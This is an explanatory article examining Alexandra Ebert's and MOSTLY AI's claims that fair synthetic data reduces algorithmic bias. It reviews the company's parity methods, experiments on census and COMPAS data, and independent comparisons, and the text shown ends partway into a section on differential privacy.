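# Alexandra Ebert on fair synthetic data as a tool against algorithmic bias

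## What Ebert proposes and what she claims for it

Fair synthetic data consists of artificial records that a machine-learning model generates to imitate real ones, but which deliberately satisfy a definition of fairness chosen beforehand. Alexandra Ebert, for years a senior executive at the Vienna company MOSTLY AI, has argued since 2020 that organisations can use such data to reduce algorithmic bias, the tendency of automated decisions to treat one group of people worse than another.

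Ebert came to the subject from marketing and economics. According to Electronic Specifier's *MOSTLY AI*, a profile from October 2025, she wrote a thesis on how artificial intelligence would develop in Europe under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, for which she talked to a founder of MOSTLY AI, among others. She hosts the company's Data Democratization Podcast. OECD's *Alexandra Ebert* lists her as chair of an expert group on synthetic data at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and as a member of the OECD's own group on AI, data and privacy and the UK Financial Conduct Authority's synthetic data group. She was long Chief Trust Officer, but by June 2025 she was Chief AI and Data Democratisation Officer, a post she still held at the time of the October profile.

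She has a commercial interest in the idea. MOSTLY AI sold software for making synthetic data, and its manual page *Fair synthetic data* explains how to turn on the fairness setting. FF News' *Molten Ventures leads $25 million Series B in synthetic data platform* reports one of the company's investment rounds, and Enterprise AI World's *MOSTLY AI Launches Open Source Toolkit for Synthetic Data Creation* lists Citi Bank and the US Department of Homeland Security among the company's clients.

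### Bias, synthetic data and parity

A prediction model learns to match past cases as closely as possible. If a bank trains one on ten years of loan decisions in which loan officers turned down women more often than similar men, the model will do the same. More data does not help, because the extra records contain the same pattern. MOSTLY AI gives the example of Amazon's recruiting algorithm, which learned from a mostly male technical workforce and marked down résumés that contained the word "women".

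Synthetic data began as a way to protect privacy. A model called the generator learns the patterns in the real records, such as which incomes go with which ages, occupations and postcodes. It then creates new records from scratch, so no row belongs to a real person. Safeguards leave out cases unusual enough to identify someone, such as Ebert's example of a billionaire's bank account. Because every record is new, the people who train the generator can also change the patterns.

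The change that Ebert and her colleagues chose is statistical parity. It requires that the rate of a favourable outcome, the target, be the same whatever a person's sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. In symbols, for a loan:

P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied, and the bank approved 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The parity gap is 20 percentage points. A generator that satisfied parity would produce records with the same mix of applicants and the same total approvals, but about 50 approvals in each group.

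Parity means that each group is accepted at the same rate, even if the numbers accepted differ. MOSTLY AI gives the example of 200 women and 300 men applying for 100 seats in an orchestra. Accepting a fifth of each group yields 40 women and 60 men, which satisfies parity. In lending, parity also doesn't determine which women and which men should get the loans.

Deleting the column for sex isn't enough, because other columns, called proxies, still reveal it. Suppose that in the loan example 80 of the 100 women live in a northern postcode and 80 of the 100 men in a southern one, and that the old approvals depended on sex alone. The records then show approval rates of 44% in the north and 56% in the south. A model trained without the sex column, which approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above one half, will accept everybody in the south and nobody in the north, so it approves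 80 men and 20 women. The gap between men's and women's approval rates grows from 20 points in the records to 60 points in the model's decisions.

Real data contains many proxies for sensitive attributes. In *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021) mention a person's neighbourhood, phone, car and clothes shops, from which even a human could make a fair guess at sex or skin colour. Deleting all of them would leave little worth learning from. They therefore advise keeping the sensitive attribute in the data, because developers can measure and correct a gap between men and women only if they know each person's sex.

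### Where the idea came from

The idea came from Paul Tiwald, a theoretical physicist by training who was MOSTLY AI's first employee and led its data science team. Ebert introduced him as "the brains behind the idea" in *Fair synthetic data and ethical algorithms*, an episode of her podcast for the company. In the episode, Tiwald traces the idea to the Christmas break of 2019, when he read *The Ethical Algorithm* by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, which covers privacy in its first chapter and fairness in its second. The company already had a product for privacy, and Tiwald wondered whether the same technology could be used for fairness.

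MOSTLY AI presented the concept in 2020, in five blog posts published within a week. Ebert and Daniel Soukup signed parts four and five, which set out the method. The 2021 paper, written for a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, lists Tiwald as first author and Ebert as second. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald wrote the 2023 sequel, *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, without her. Ebert contributed to the first texts and has since done a great deal of public advocacy.

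The method itself adds a second goal to the training of the generator. Training normally minimises an accuracy loss, a number that grows as the synthetic records drift away from the patterns in the real ones. Tiwald and colleagues add a fairness loss that is proportional to the parity gap, so that training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = accuracy loss + λ × fairness loss

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a smaller gap. Ebert and her two co-authors point out that Manisha and Gujar described a very similar penalty in 2018 for training fair classifiers. The new step was moving the penalty from the model that makes the predictions to the model that makes the data.

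### The claims

That move is the basis of Ebert's main claim that an organisation can correct bias once, at the source, and leave everything downstream alone. Ebert and Soukup illustrate this with an invented firm, Got Big Data Company, that hires a vendor, SmartUp AI, to build a predictive model. The firm first generates a fair synthetic copy of its customer data. The vendor trains an ordinary model on the copy, without special knowledge of bias correction, and returns it for use on real customers. A downstream model is one that, like this one, is trained on synthetic data and then used on real people. Tiwald compares this to privacy, where a company that masks real data has to keep track of it at every hand-over, while one that synthesises the data deals with the problem before handing anything over.

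"Once" needs a qualification, which Ebert and Soukup mention in passing: the data is fair "with respect to the modeling task at hand". The penalty applies only to the target and the sensitive attributes that the user names. A bank that has equalised loan approvals between men and women can't assume that the data is also fair for credit limits, or between older and younger applicants, and would have to generate it again for those.

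Ebert also argues that data should reflect the world as people would like it to be. When Tiwald remarked on the podcast that customers could have data in the shape they need, she went further and spoke of "modeling the data in the way you would like to see the world". The 2021 paper similarly refers to "the worlds that we strive to live in". In the blog post, she and Soukup defend parity by imagining a perfect world in which sex and skin colour make no difference to people's lives. In that world, they reason, the same fraction of women and men would earn more than $50,000 a year. This is a moral premise rather than a finding, and they grant that no single metric suits every situation.

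It also means that data showing the world as it should be is useless for finding out how unfair the world is, a practical consequence missing from the advocacy. In the same blog series, MOSTLY AI recommends that companies give synthetic data to outside auditors who look for bias in algorithms. Those auditors would need uncorrected synthetic data, because the correction would remove most of the gap they were looking for.

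Ebert's most important claim is that ordinary models trained on fair synthetic data come out fair. Ebert and Soukup write that "out-of-the-box" models treat women and men "near equally", and that this is due solely to the data, since nobody constrained the models themselves. On the podcast Ebert said, a little more carefully, that the models are "implicitly fair with respect to the fairness definition you applied". The way the data is constructed doesn't guarantee this, because the synthetic men and women have equal rates of the target, but the model then scores real applicants, whose jobs and postcodes still differ by sex. The claim therefore depends on experiments. In the first ones, on a single set of US census records, the gap between women and men narrowed but did not quite close.

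MOSTLY AI has been inconsistent about how much accuracy is lost when synthetic data is made fair. Ebert and Soukup report "very little compromise" in the accuracy of the rest of the data. According to an unsigned part of the same series, fairness "would inevitably come at the cost of maximum accuracy", which the weight λ also implies. In another post, MOSTLY AI promises parity "without sacrificing model performance". This is the strongest of the three claims, and there is no reason to attribute it to Ebert.

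She and Soukup also call the product a "two-in-one tool" for privacy and fairness, because its artificial records belong to no real person and also carry the corrected rates. The two aims can conflict, though. Ebert told Electronic Specifier that older anonymisation strips out rare cases, and that with them "you lose the minorities". Yet by her own account, the privacy safeguards in the company's generator also exclude unique records, including a handful of rare medical cases. A synthetic data set may well keep far more of a minority than a masked one does, but the smallest groups remain the hardest to protect and represent at the same time, and a parity constraint does not solve that problem.

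Finally, Ebert holds that engineers should not decide what fairness means. Tiwald illustrated the problem on the podcast with a two-year-old and a four-year-old sharing six pieces of chocolate. The younger child wants three each, while the older wants four because of being twice as old. Both claims are reasonable, and no calculation can settle which is fair. Ebert favours standing ethics committees that draw on several departments and sometimes on customers, and that join a project at its start. "Not one single person should be responsible for it," she said of ethics. She sees an advantage in the difficulty, because an algorithm needs an exact definition, so people have to debate a question they might otherwise have avoided. In 2025 she was still making this case, and she now wanted lawyers, ethicists and philosophers involved too. The software cannot enforce any of this, since whoever configures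 the data set can pick the target column and the sensitive columns without consulting a committee.

### The $20,000 raise

Reporters sometimes asked the company why, if women in the census data earn less than men, it didn't simply add $20,000 to every woman's annual income in the data. Ebert put the same question to Tiwald on the podcast.

Tiwald answered that income is related to everything else in the record, and a person who edits that column by hand cannot follow the effects through all the others. The edit damages the data and may introduce new biases. Ebert added that the women given higher incomes would still drive the same cars, shop in the same way and spend the same amounts. Tiwald said that rural areas, where people typically earn less, would suddenly have many high-earning women. They say the generator avoids these problems by optimising jointly for accuracy and fairness, which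 favours records in which the income gap has shrunk while the other relationships stay plausible.

The reply is convincing against the raise as the reporters described it. A flat $20,000 would produce parity only by luck, because what counts in this data is whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the raise would lift some women over that line and leave others below it. But a flat raise is a crude adjustment. The reply does not show that a generator does better than the more careful ways of adjusting data or models that statisticians already had, and only a direct comparison could show that.

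### Equal rates and missing people

Ebert also recommends synthetic data for "up-sampling", which means adding records of a kind that the original data has too few of. This is easy to confuse with parity correction, but ODSC's *Beyond Real* (2025), the notes to a June 2025 podcast interview with her, lists it separately from parity constraints and gives fraud as the example of a rare event. Up-sampling can also add records for a small group of people.

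Up-sampling addresses a different problem. MOSTLY AI cites a face-recognition system that was right about 99% of male faces but recognised black women only two times in three, after training on images of which 80% showed white people. The cause was too few examples rather than prejudice like a loan officer's. If the bank's files held 1,000 men and only 50 women, with approval rates of 60% and 40%, up-sampling could add 950 artificial records of women. A model would then give women as much weight as men, but the new records would still show an approval rate of about 40%. Parity correction would bring the two rates together but leave women as scarce as before. Neither method can add information about women that the 50 real records do not contain.

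### Her statements since 2024

Ebert's claims about fairness have not changed much. The 2025 interview still covered parity constraints, and its notes link to the 2021 paper as evidence and quote the question "what if our data was as inclusive as we needed it to be?" Her emphasis has shifted, however. Fairness was one of many topics in that interview, along with access to data in regulated industries, AI agents and the company's $100,000 prize for privacy-safe synthetic data. In the October 2025 profile she talked about privacy, open data and diverse teams, and parity did not come up.

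On 9 June 2026, Syntho, a synthetic data firm in Amsterdam, announced that it had bought the trademark of MOSTLY AI, the company behind the product, along with "related assets". It said the brand would continue as "MOSTLY AI, powered by Syntho". Numeum, a French trade association, reproduces the announcement in its directory entry *MOSTLY AI* (2026). The announcement does not specify the assets or mention Ebert, so her last confirmed post is the one she held in October 2025.

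## MOSTLY AI's own experiments

MOSTLY AI's researchers have published two methods for making synthetic data fair. The 2021 method applies a fairness penalty while the generator trains. The 2023 method, by Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald, corrects the data afterwards, as the company's product does. The company tested both methods itself, mostly on census records.

### A penalty during training

The software trains a generator on small groups of records called mini-batches, adjusting it slightly after each one. Ebert and Soukup explain that in the 2021 method, the software recalculates the fairness penalty for every mini-batch.

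Suppose the accuracy loss is 2.00 and the parity gap is 0.20, and an adjustment would cut the gap to 0.05 but raise the accuracy loss to 2.10. With a fairness weight of 5, the adjustment lowers the total loss from 3.00 to 2.35, so training favors it. With a weight of 0.5, it raises the total loss from 2.10 to 2.125, so the gap stays at 0.20.

The main test used Adult, a set of about 49,000 records from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to study fairness. The target is whether a person earns more than $50,000, which is true of 30.79% of men and 10.96% of women in the real records. The team trained the generator 50 times, and in the synthetic data an average of 25% of men and 22% of women were high earners, with little variation between runs. The gap shrank from about 20 percentage points to 3. The women's rate rose from roughly a third of the men's to 88% of it, which meets the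 "four-fifths rule", a common standard that requires at least 80%.

The men's rate fell because the generator was still meant to reproduce everything else, including the overall share of high earners, which Ebert and Soukup say it preserved. Women make up about a third of the records in a slightly smaller version of the data, according to *TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025). At that proportion, the number of high-earning women per 1,000 people rises from about 36 in the real data to 72 in the synthetic data, while the number of high-earning men falls from about 208 to 169, so the total stays nearly the same. At full parity with the same overall share, about 24% of each group would be high earners.

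### Models trained on the corrected census data

Ebert's most important claim concerns the downstream model, so the team also trained logistic regressions, simple models that estimate a probability from a weighted sum of a person's attributes. They trained some on real records and others on the fair synthetic data, and tested all of them on real records that they had held back. Tiwald and colleagues report three average scores:

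| Trained on | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 85.49% | 91.17% | 67.04% |
| Fair synthetic data | 84.13% | 88.34% | 59.8% |

Accuracy is the share of people the model classifies correctly. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners and the share of real high earners the model finds, so it is low if either share is low.

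Tiwald and colleagues call this performance "very competitive", and accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. But about three-quarters of the people in Adult are low earners, so a model that labelled everybody a low earner would be right about 75% of the time. F1, which doesn't count correctly labelled low earners, fell by more than seven points. The accuracy and F1 figures imply that the model trained on real data correctly identifies about 148 high earners in every 1,000 people, and the one trained on fair data about 118. Roughly 243 in 1,000 are high earners, so the first model finds about 61% of them and the second about 49%.

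Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because the team scored the model's predictions against the real, unequal incomes. It is unclear how much of the loss came from the fairness correction. Training on synthetic data usually lowers accuracy somewhat even without a correction, and the team did not test a model trained on uncorrected synthetic data.

The evidence that the models treated women and men "nearly equally" is weaker. It is a chart of the predicted probabilities for each sex, in which the two curves lie much closer together than for the model trained on real data. The paper gives no parity gap for the models' decisions, so readers can't measure the improvement.

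There is good reason to expect some improvement. Ebert and Soukup report that the correction visibly changed only the correlation between sex and income. Women in the synthetic data therefore still tend to have lower-paid occupations, and those occupations still tend to go with low incomes, yet women as a group earn almost as much as men. This is possible only if synthetic women are, on balance, more likely to be high earners than synthetic men with similar jobs. The regression used sex as an input, so it could learn this advantage and apply it to real women.

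"Ordinary" modelling therefore works here only if it includes the sensitive attribute, which could be a problem when a company hands the data to an outside vendor. If the vendor deletes the sex column, perhaps believing this is fair, the model can no longer apply the advantage. It would then have to rely on women's occupations and other attributes, and part of the gap would return.

### Risk scores for defendants

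Ebert and Soukup also tried the penalty on COMPAS, a data set of American defendants with scores that predict whether they will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had made it famous by investigating racial bias in the scores. In the original data, 59% of African Americans and 35% of Caucasians had high risk scores. In the synthetic data, the figures were 49% and 48%.

This gap is smaller than the three points left in the census test, but the correction targeted the risk score itself and did not use data on whether the defendants actually reoffended. A model trained on this data learns to reproduce a revised version of the old scores, and the "minimal compromise in predictive accuracy" that Ebert and Soukup report also refers to predicting the scores. The experiment shows that the generator can equalise scores between two groups, but it provides no evidence that the new scores predict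 crime better.

The method equalized the rates of high scores partly by rating more white defendants as dangerous, with no new information about them. For every 100 African American defendants, 10 fewer had a high score, and for every 100 Caucasian defendants, 13 more did. Ebert and Soukup call the result "quite impressive", and it is as an exercise in removing a correlation, but a court would want to know who the extra 13 defendants were.

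### Proxies and combined groups

To test whether a proxy could reintroduce unfairness through the corrected data, the team added an artificial column to Adult. The column was 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men, and 0 for everyone else. The penalty used only sex and income, but in the synthetic data the correlation between the artificial column and income nearly vanished too. Tiwald and colleagues conclude that the method "successfully accounts for (hidden) proxy attributes".

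The test is too easy to support this conclusion. The team made the column from sex and chance alone, so it could be related to income only through sex. In the real data, about 15% of people with a 1 are high earners, against 30% of those with a 0, because most people with a 1 are women and most with a 0 are men. If women's and men's rates become 22% and 25%, the same calculation gives about 23% for people with a 1 and 25% for those with a 0, so the generator only has to keep the proxy as it was.

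Real proxies are different. Occupation and working hours are related to sex but also affect income directly, so they remain linked to income even when sex no longer is. Ebert and Soukup themselves report that the other correlations stayed visibly the same. A harder test would have measured how much a column such as occupation still made a downstream model's decisions differ between women and men.

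The team also corrected for race and sex at once, which raises a problem that Kearns and others call "fairness gerrymandering". Suppose that four groups are the same size, and that 40% of black women and white men are high earners but only 20% of black men and white women. The rate is then 30% for women, men, black people and white people alike, so separate penalties for race and sex would correct nothing, even though two of the four groups have half the rate of the others. The team therefore penalised differences among all four groups. The groups' rates moved much closer together but did not become equal, and Tiwald and colleagues say that a higher fairness weight would narrow the remaining gap.

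### Correcting the data after training

With the penalty, the user had to choose the target, the sensitive attributes and the fairness weight before training, and had to retrain the generator to change any of them. The penalty also controlled only the share of high earners in the data, whereas an organisation usually acts on a model's scores. A bank might approve everyone with a score above 0.5 this year and above 0.3 next year. Groups with the same average score can fare differently under such a cut-off. If every woman scores 0.3, while half the men score 0.6 and the other half 0, the averages are equal, but a bank with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve half the men and no women.

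Krchova and colleagues therefore aimed for what they call strong statistical parity, which requires equal rates at every possible cut-off t:

P(score ≥ t | woman) = P(score ≥ t | man), for all t

This means giving both groups the same distribution of scores. Krchova and colleagues first generated ordinary synthetic data and trained a classifier on it to estimate each synthetic person's probability of having a high income. They then matched the women's probabilities to the men's by rank, using 100 evenly spaced points in each distribution. This gave them a function f that converts a woman's probability into that of a man with the same rank. Finally, they redrew each woman's income at random using her new probability and left the men's incomes unchanged.

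A strength setting, also written λ but now running from 0 to 1, mixes the new probability with the old one:

new probability = λ × f(p) + (1 − λ) × p

For example, a synthetic woman might have a probability p of 0.10, which is higher than that of 60% of the women. If a man who ranks above 60% of the men has a probability of 0.30, then f(0.10) = 0.30. At λ = 0.5 her new probability is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20, which is the chance that the software gives her a high income. At λ = 1 the chance is 0.30, and at λ = 0 it remains 0.10.

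This version raises women's rates without lowering men's, so the overall share of high earners no longer stays fixed. At full strength on Adult, that share would rise from about 24% to about 30%. A bank that corrected its loan data this way would train its model on more approvals than it had granted. In their workshop slides, Krchova and colleagues mention that a user could instead lower the better-off group's scores, or do some of both.

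The team ran its tests on Adult and a 2001 Dutch census. For the census, the models predicted whether a person had a prestigious occupation, which almost 63% of men and 33% of women did. For each data set, the team trained four kinds of model on ten synthetic versions and measured the parity gap on held-out real records at 101 cut-offs between 0 and 1. The table shows the average gap and the AUC (here on a scale from 0 to 1) for the best-performing model on each data set. These were XGBoost on Adult and LightGBM on the Dutch census, both of which combine many decision trees.

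| Training data | Adult: mean gap | Adult: AUC | Dutch: mean gap | Dutch: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.198 | 0.929 | 0.288 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0 | 0.198 | 0.920 | 0.291 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.917 | 0.214 | 0.909 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.911 | 0.140 | 0.901 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.75 | 0.049 | 0.901 | 0.067 | 0.885 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.889 | 0.019 | 0.864 |

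These are the best results the company has published. They include the downstream gap, which was not reported in 2021, and it almost disappears. The row for λ = 0 also separates the loss in performance caused by synthesis from the loss caused by the fairness correction. On Adult, synthetic data without correction lowers the AUC by 0.009, and the full correction lowers it by another 0.031.

On the Dutch data, the first quarter of the correction narrows the gap by 0.077 and lowers AUC by only 0.002, while the last quarter narrows the gap by 0.048 and lowers AUC by 0.021. An organisation willing to accept half the original gap would lose very little accuracy. Krchova and colleagues put the largest loss of AUC at 5 percentage points, but in their own results the AUC of random forests, another tree-based method, fell from 0.892 to 0.831 on the Dutch data, a loss of about 6 points.

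### "Naively fair" data

Krchova and colleagues also warn against "naively fair synthetic data", which satisfies parity itself but does not lead to fair predictions. One can make such data by copying the records of high-earning women until the share of high earners is the same among women and men.

Suppose that 10 of 100 women are high earners, and that these 10 are the only managers. Adding about 29 copies of the managers' records brings the women's rate of high earners to 30%, the same as the men's. But a model trained on the enlarged data learns that female managers have high incomes and other women don't, which was already true in the original data. When it scores the original 100 women, it still predicts high incomes for only the 10 managers. The rank method avoids this because it also raises the probability of a high income for women in other jobs, so the model learns to score them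 higher.

The warning also applies to the company's first method. The 2021 penalty depended only on the rates within the data, so it did not rule out a naive solution. The chart of predicted probabilities suggests that the generator found a better one, but the penalty did not guarantee this. Krchova and colleagues cite work by other groups in support of their warning, including the developers of DECAF, a generator based on cause and effect.

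Even the newer method requires the generator to reproduce the real data well and the downstream model to predict the target about as well as the generator does. The data owner can't control the second condition once a vendor builds the model. All four kinds of model in the tests were strong, tree-based predictors, so the experiments don't show what happens when a vendor chooses a much weaker one. Ebert's idea that a company can correct the data and leave everything downstream unchanged therefore depends on the model the vendor builds.

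### From the paper to the product

MOSTLY AI released the fairness feature to customers on 3 July 2024, according to its *Release notes*. The feature works on the same principle as the 2023 method but needs no separate classifier. The generator produces a record one column at a time. Tiwald, Krchova and colleagues (2025) explain in *TabularARGN* that it trains on the columns in constantly changing order, so it can later produce them in any order. When a user turns fairness on, the software generates the target column last and adjusts its probabilities according to the sensitive attributes already generated. Users can change the balance between fairness and accuracy without retraining, as Krchova, Vargas Vieyra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Democratizing Tabular Data Access with an Open-Source Synthetic-Data SDK*.

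In a blog post about the feature, MOSTLY AI describes a test on the Adult dataset with ten LightGBM models and with both sex and race as sensitive attributes. The average predicted probability of a high income rose from 0.109 to 0.228 for women and fell from 0.304 to 0.236 for men. Accuracy dropped from 87.1% to 84.5% and AUC from 0.928 to 0.892. Both groups ended up near the overall average, as they did in 2021, whereas in the 2023 experiments women rose to the men's level. The published results for the 2023 method therefore do not fully represent the product. Panagiotou and colleagues, who tested the company's generator independently, found larger remaining gaps on both censuses.

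Results for small groups were erratic in the company's test. Women whose race the census records as "Other" went from an average of 0.026, the lowest of any group, to 0.354, the highest. Men in the same category ended with the lowest average, 0.191. MOSTLY AI attributes this to the small number of such people in the data. The company promotes the product as a way to help underrepresented groups, but the correction overshot by a wide margin for the smallest of them.

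The product also covers fewer definitions of fairness than the early plans did. In 2020 Ebert and Soukup wrote that they had successfully tried stricter definitions, including equalized odds, which requires a model to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. They promised details in a later article. The 2023 paper deals only with statistical parity, which is also the only definition in MOSTLY AI's manual.

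### The missing comparison

Everyone who ran these experiments worked for the company that sold the product, except Soukup, who gave no company affiliation on the 2021 paper. They chose the data sets, the models and the measures. They also reported the loss of accuracy and repeated their runs, and anyone can obtain the public data and check the results. But public benchmarks are an easy setting, with clean tables and a single yes-or-no target, and other researchers have criticised both Adult and COMPAS as tests of fairness. MOSTLY AI used the census data again when Tiwald demonstrated the finished feature. None of the experiments tested a model in use at a bank or an employer, where applicants change over time and staff can overrule a score.

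A more basic problem is that neither paper compares its method with another way of removing bias. The 2021 paper compares fair synthetic data only with the original records. The 2023 paper adds one other comparison, with synthetic data generated without the fairness correction.

Krchova and colleagues took the idea of aligning two groups' scores from earlier research on classifiers. A bank could instead train a model on its real records and apply the same adjustment directly to real applicants' scores, without synthetic data. This might preserve more accuracy, since it avoids both the errors made in imitating real data and the training of a second model on randomly redrawn outcomes. The bank could still give synthetic data to a vendor without exposing its customers' records. MOSTLY AI could have used the data and models it already had to measure whether the synthetic data approach is less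 accurate or less fair than adjusting the scores directly.

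## Tests by other researchers and evidence from practice

Panagiotou and colleagues tested MOSTLY AI's own generator. Other researchers have tested related methods, and their work is still relevant to Ebert's main claim that ordinary models trained on fair data treat real people fairly.

### Why fair data can produce unfair models

A model trained on data that satisfies statistical parity can still violate it, as van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues explained in *DECAF* (2021). This can happen at the bank with two postcodes because four-fifths of its female applicants live in the north and four-fifths of its male applicants live in the south, where it approved more people.

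Suppose a generator imitates these records but assigns sex at random. Synthetic women and men are equally likely to live in the south and have the same approval rate, so the data satisfies parity. A model trained on this data learns to approve people in the south. It appears fair when tested on new synthetic applicants, approving half the women and half the men, but it approves 80 men and 20 women among the real applicants.

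Van Breugel and colleagues therefore call synthetic data fair only in relation to a particular real population. The best possible model trained on the data must satisfy the chosen definition of fairness when it makes predictions about people in that population.

Their generator, DECAF, has a separate small network for each column. Each network takes as input only the columns that a causal diagram marks as direct causes of its own column. After training, the user can cut links in the diagram. For example, to cut the link from postcode to approval, the software gives the approval network a random postcode instead of the record's own. The record keeps its postcode, but that postcode no longer affects approval.

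Parity requires cutting the link between the outcome and every column associated with sex in the real population. Van Breugel and colleagues prove that the best model trained on such data will satisfy parity in that population, provided the relevant parts of the diagram are correct. But a column such as occupation may also help predict who will repay a loan, and the cut removes that information too. A milder version, conditional fairness, keeps routes through columns the user considers legitimate.

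On Adult, models trained on the original data had a parity gap of 0.180 and an AUC of 0.807. The full parity cut reduced the gap to 0.001 but also lowered the AUC to 0.672. The milder cut left a gap of 0.039 and an AUC of 0.769, so it removed over three-quarters of the gap with less than a third of the full cut's AUC loss. Krchova and colleagues lost far less AUC with their rank method, probably because it preserves the order of people within each sex. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and measured the gap differently.

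These are losses only if the recorded outcomes are the right ones to predict. In another experiment, van Breugel and colleagues took credit records and changed some approvals for one ethnic group to refusals. They generated synthetic data from the altered records, trained models on it, and tested them against the original records. As they added more bias, models trained on uncorrected synthetic data ranked applicants less accurately, and the corrected data gave better results. A correction can therefore improve accuracy when the records are biased and the test data is not, but a real bank rarely has unbiased outcomes to test against.

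### A comparison on student records

Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, compared DECAF with four other generators on three sets of student records:

- 395 pupils taking mathematics at a Portuguese secondary school, with sex as the sensitive attribute
- 5,550 students at the Open University, with disability as the sensitive attribute
- 21,792 American law students, with race as the sensitive attribute

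Two of the other generators, CTGAN and the small language model DistilGPT2, are designed to produce realistic data, while ADS-GAN and PATE-GAN are designed to protect privacy. The team trained four kinds of model to predict which students would pass and tested them on data from real students.

Their fairness score averages the differences between groups in error rates, the share of positive cases the model finds, and how well the model separates passes from failures across all cut-offs. The score is 1 when groups fare equally, and it does not include statistical parity.

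DECAF's fairness score was 0.91 on all three data sets, against 0.93, 0.86 and 0.87 for real data, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it balances privacy and fairness best. But its AUC was 0.47, 0.51 and 0.71, against 0.97, 0.62 and 0.84 for real data, so on the first two sets the models predicted about as well as chance. Such a model makes mistakes about equally often in every group, which gives it a high fairness score even though it is useless. The privacy score has a similar flaw, because two of its four components rise when the synthetic data differs more from the real data. Only the data set on law students provides a meaningful test, and there DECAF improved fairness by 0.04 and lowered AUC by 0.13. The team used default settings, so a tuned version might do better.

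Liu and colleagues also applied four standard corrections to both the real and the synthetic data. One deletes the sensitive attribute, another removes its linear correlations with other columns, and a third makes the columns' distributions more alike across groups. The fourth, reweighing, gives more weight to under-represented combinations, such as disabled students who passed.

They conclude that these corrections improve synthetic data more than real data. That is true of the percentage gains, but some synthetic data sets started from a lower score. The table shows the effect of reweighing on the law students' data. Each final fairness score is calculated from the published starting score and percentage change.

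| Training data | Fairness before | Change | Fairness after | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.87 | +5.7% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ADS-GAN | 0.85 | +7.9% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| CTGAN | 0.75 | +21.5% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| DECAF | 0.91 | +1.7% | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.82 | +13.3% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.90 | +0.6% | 0.91 | 0.53 |

CTGAN's large gain brings it roughly level with corrected real data, which also gives the most accurate models. By the same calculation, four of the five synthetic sets are slightly ahead of real data for the Open University, but four of the five are behind it for the Portuguese pupils. Correcting synthetic data had no consistent advantage. Liu and colleagues generated each synthetic data set only once and tested the Portuguese models on only about 120 pupils, so small differences may be due to chance.

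### The same cuts in newer generators

DECAF's poor accuracy might come from its older type of generator. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, applied DECAF's cuts to nine generators in 2,520 runs on Adult and COMPAS. Some, like DECAF, were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that learns to detect its fakes. The nine also included diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into records, and marginals-based generators, which build records to match counts of how often values occur together. The table gives the parity gap and then the AUC on real people in Adult.

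| Generator family | No cut | Legitimate routes spared | Full parity cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 0.210 / 0.794 | 0.125 / 0.737 | 0.103 / 0.640 |
| GAN | 0.164 / 0.770 | 0.036 / 0.612 | 0.018 / 0.535 |
| Diffusion | 0.159 / 0.805 | 0.039 / 0.622 | 0.025 / 0.493 |

The gap narrowed in every family, although nobody constrained the models themselves. This is good evidence for one part of Ebert's claim, that a correction in the data can carry over to downstream models. However, the models lose much of their predictive power. Golob and colleagues say their diffusion model produces the fairest data, but after the full cut on Adult, models trained on it predict no better than chance. They report an average loss of about 0.15 AUC from the full cut. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, that is half its advantage over chance, which is 0.50.

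The full cut barely changed how closely the synthetic data resembled the real data, with the average distance between them for pairs of columns changing by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that checked only whether its synthetic data looked realistic would not notice that models could no longer learn much from it.

### Correcting the data or the decisions

MOSTLY AI never compared its method with adjusting a model's decisions directly. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) made that comparison for other methods in *Where to Intervene?*. They generated synthetic versions of four data sets, then corrected the data, the model's training or its finished decisions. They judged the results by a score that combined accuracy with fairness.

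Adjusting the decisions worked better than correcting the data in 72.8% of comparisons, though the average margin was small. This result isn't conclusive about MOSTLY AI's approach, because the data corrections tested were older techniques such as reweighing. Reweighing resembles the copying of records that Krchova and colleagues warn produces "naively fair" data. Their rank method might have done better.

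Golob and colleagues added DECAF's cuts to the same benchmark, using a different generator. With a moderate privacy setting, the full parity cut left a gap of 0.006 on Adult, against 0.015 for the best adjustment of decisions. On COMPAS, the adjustment left a much smaller gap than the cut, 0.023 against 0.148. All these models were about as accurate as a rule that always predicts the more common outcome, so neither result is a strong reason to use the method that did better.

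Golob and colleagues give a different reason for correcting bias at the source. People who train models on a published data set can drop or alter a later adjustment, but they can't undo a correction made before publication. This is close to Ebert's own argument, and it is strongest when the data owner can't control who builds the models.

### Whether privacy brings fairness

Ebert and Soukup promote fair synthetic data as a tool for both privacy and fairness. Researchers usually test this combination with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's record can barely affect the output. Generators achieve it by adding noise, and a lower value of the parameter ε means more noise and stronger privacy. The noise can harm small groups most, because an error of 10 people is 1% of a count of 1,000 but 50% of a count of 20.

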